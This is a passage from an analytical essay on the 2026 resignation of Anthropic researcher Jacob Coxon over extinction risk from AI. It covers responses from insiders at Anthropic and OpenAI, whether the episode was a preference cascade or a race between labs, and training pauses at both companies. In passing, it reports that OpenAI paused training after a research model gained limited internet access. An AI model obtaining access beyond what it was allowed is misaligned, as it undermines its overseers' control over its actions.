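Coxon thought the two companies had different problems. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If he is right, telling Anthropic's employees that their colleagues are worried wouldn't help, because they already know.

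Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than people to reliably do what people intend. It is remarkable that someone in his job published such an estimate.

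The blogger paddo (2026) collected other replies in *I Agree With Jacob*. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety employees said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

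Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But he believed that slowing down could help. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

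### The critics' points about Coxon

Some critics said Coxon hadn't been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months. The July statement's list, as saved on July 28, already has him as an Anthropic employee. He resigned exactly six weeks later, so he worked there for at least six weeks.

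Coxon had also spent more than two years at OpenAI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's prediction but accepts him as a credible source on common thinking at the two labs. Coxon is a weaker source on what Anthropic's executives say in private, since a new employee may not hear much of it. The replies from Hubinger and Amodei are better evidence on that point.

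Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what competition might make it do later.

Other critics pointed to signs of coordination. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo takes this as evidence of an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees on when to publish it. Publicity could help explain why so many people saw the post, but not why Anthropic's own staff agreed with it.

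### Was it a preference cascade?

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, and paddo agrees. Paddo notes that Jan Leike gave a similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and got 6 million views, while Coxon's first post got 169 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the insiders who confirmed what Coxon had written.

Lambert (2026) argues instead, in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, that people had been giving such warnings for years without much effect, but that by September events such as the Hugging Face break-in had made the public more willing to listen. Under either explanation, the number of views shows how the public reacted but not whether lab employees had been hiding anything.

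Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki and Amodei, the best-known people who spoke in September, had all signed the July statement under their own names, as had the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. They don't fit the theory of a cascade well, because in a cascade people who have kept quiet start to speak because others have. The two OpenAI safety employees may fit it better, if they had never called for a slowdown before.

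Industry leaders had also said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. Coxon told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about possible extinction. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to the *Journal* as a "normal researcher". If he was, his fears would not have surprised the people he worked with.

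Outsiders probably didn't know how common the belief was or how plainly insiders expressed it among themselves. The July signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Six weeks later, Hubinger wrote about AI killing everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. This supports Coxon's claim that people softened their language for the press. It is evidence of a gap between the labs and the public, but not evidence that colleagues misjudged each other.

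It remains unclear how willing employees are to slow down. The July statement let people sign without revealing whether they wanted a slowdown, and Hubinger's reply was about the danger and the lack of a plan. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might still want to continue because they expect great benefits from AI or think a less careful lab would take over. The people who replied to Coxon are also a poor sample of employees. Hubinger works on alignment, the two OpenAI employees work on safety, and anyone at either company who thought Coxon was wrong had good reason not to say so to millions of worried readers.

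### What the labs did

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in in July forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

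The last pause began twelve days after Coxon resigned, but OpenAI gave the model's internet access as the reason, and the July pause followed the break-in. Both pauses look like responses to accidents, which neither pluralistic ignorance nor a rat race explains. They also count against the claim that no lab can risk stopping alone, because OpenAI did. But a short pause may set a lab back only a little, and training a model it can't contain could do it more harm.

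Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve.

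In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks. The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while they wait, and the delay doesn't bind the company's rivals. At that rate, Anthropic would have to delay training for many years to gain the extra year that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

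If mistaken beliefs about colleagues had been setting the pace of AI development, it should have slowed noticeably once more than a thousand employees and several leaders declared their concern. Four months later, the labs had made some short pauses and one delay that may gain a few days. A rat race between firms fits this better. The leaders agree in public that the pace is dangerous, but each lab keeps going and takes only the precautions it can sustain alone. Anthropic's leaders do seem willing to give up some revenue for caution, since holding back new models probably costs the company more than those steps in lost sales.

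But it's too early to call the July statement a failure, because its signers asked for government tools that would take time to build. Congress was not moving quickly to provide them. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members called for urgent action after Coxon's posts, but House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

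The labs may also misjudge each other. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, each lab may think its rivals are more reckless than they are, and something like pluralistic ignorance between companies could be making the race worse. Anthropic's delay could help test this. If other labs respond by delaying too and Anthropic then extends its own delay, they were probably in an assurance game and needed somebody to go first. If rivals use the six weeks to catch up and Anthropic never tries it again, Axios' comparison with the prisoner's dilemma will look right.
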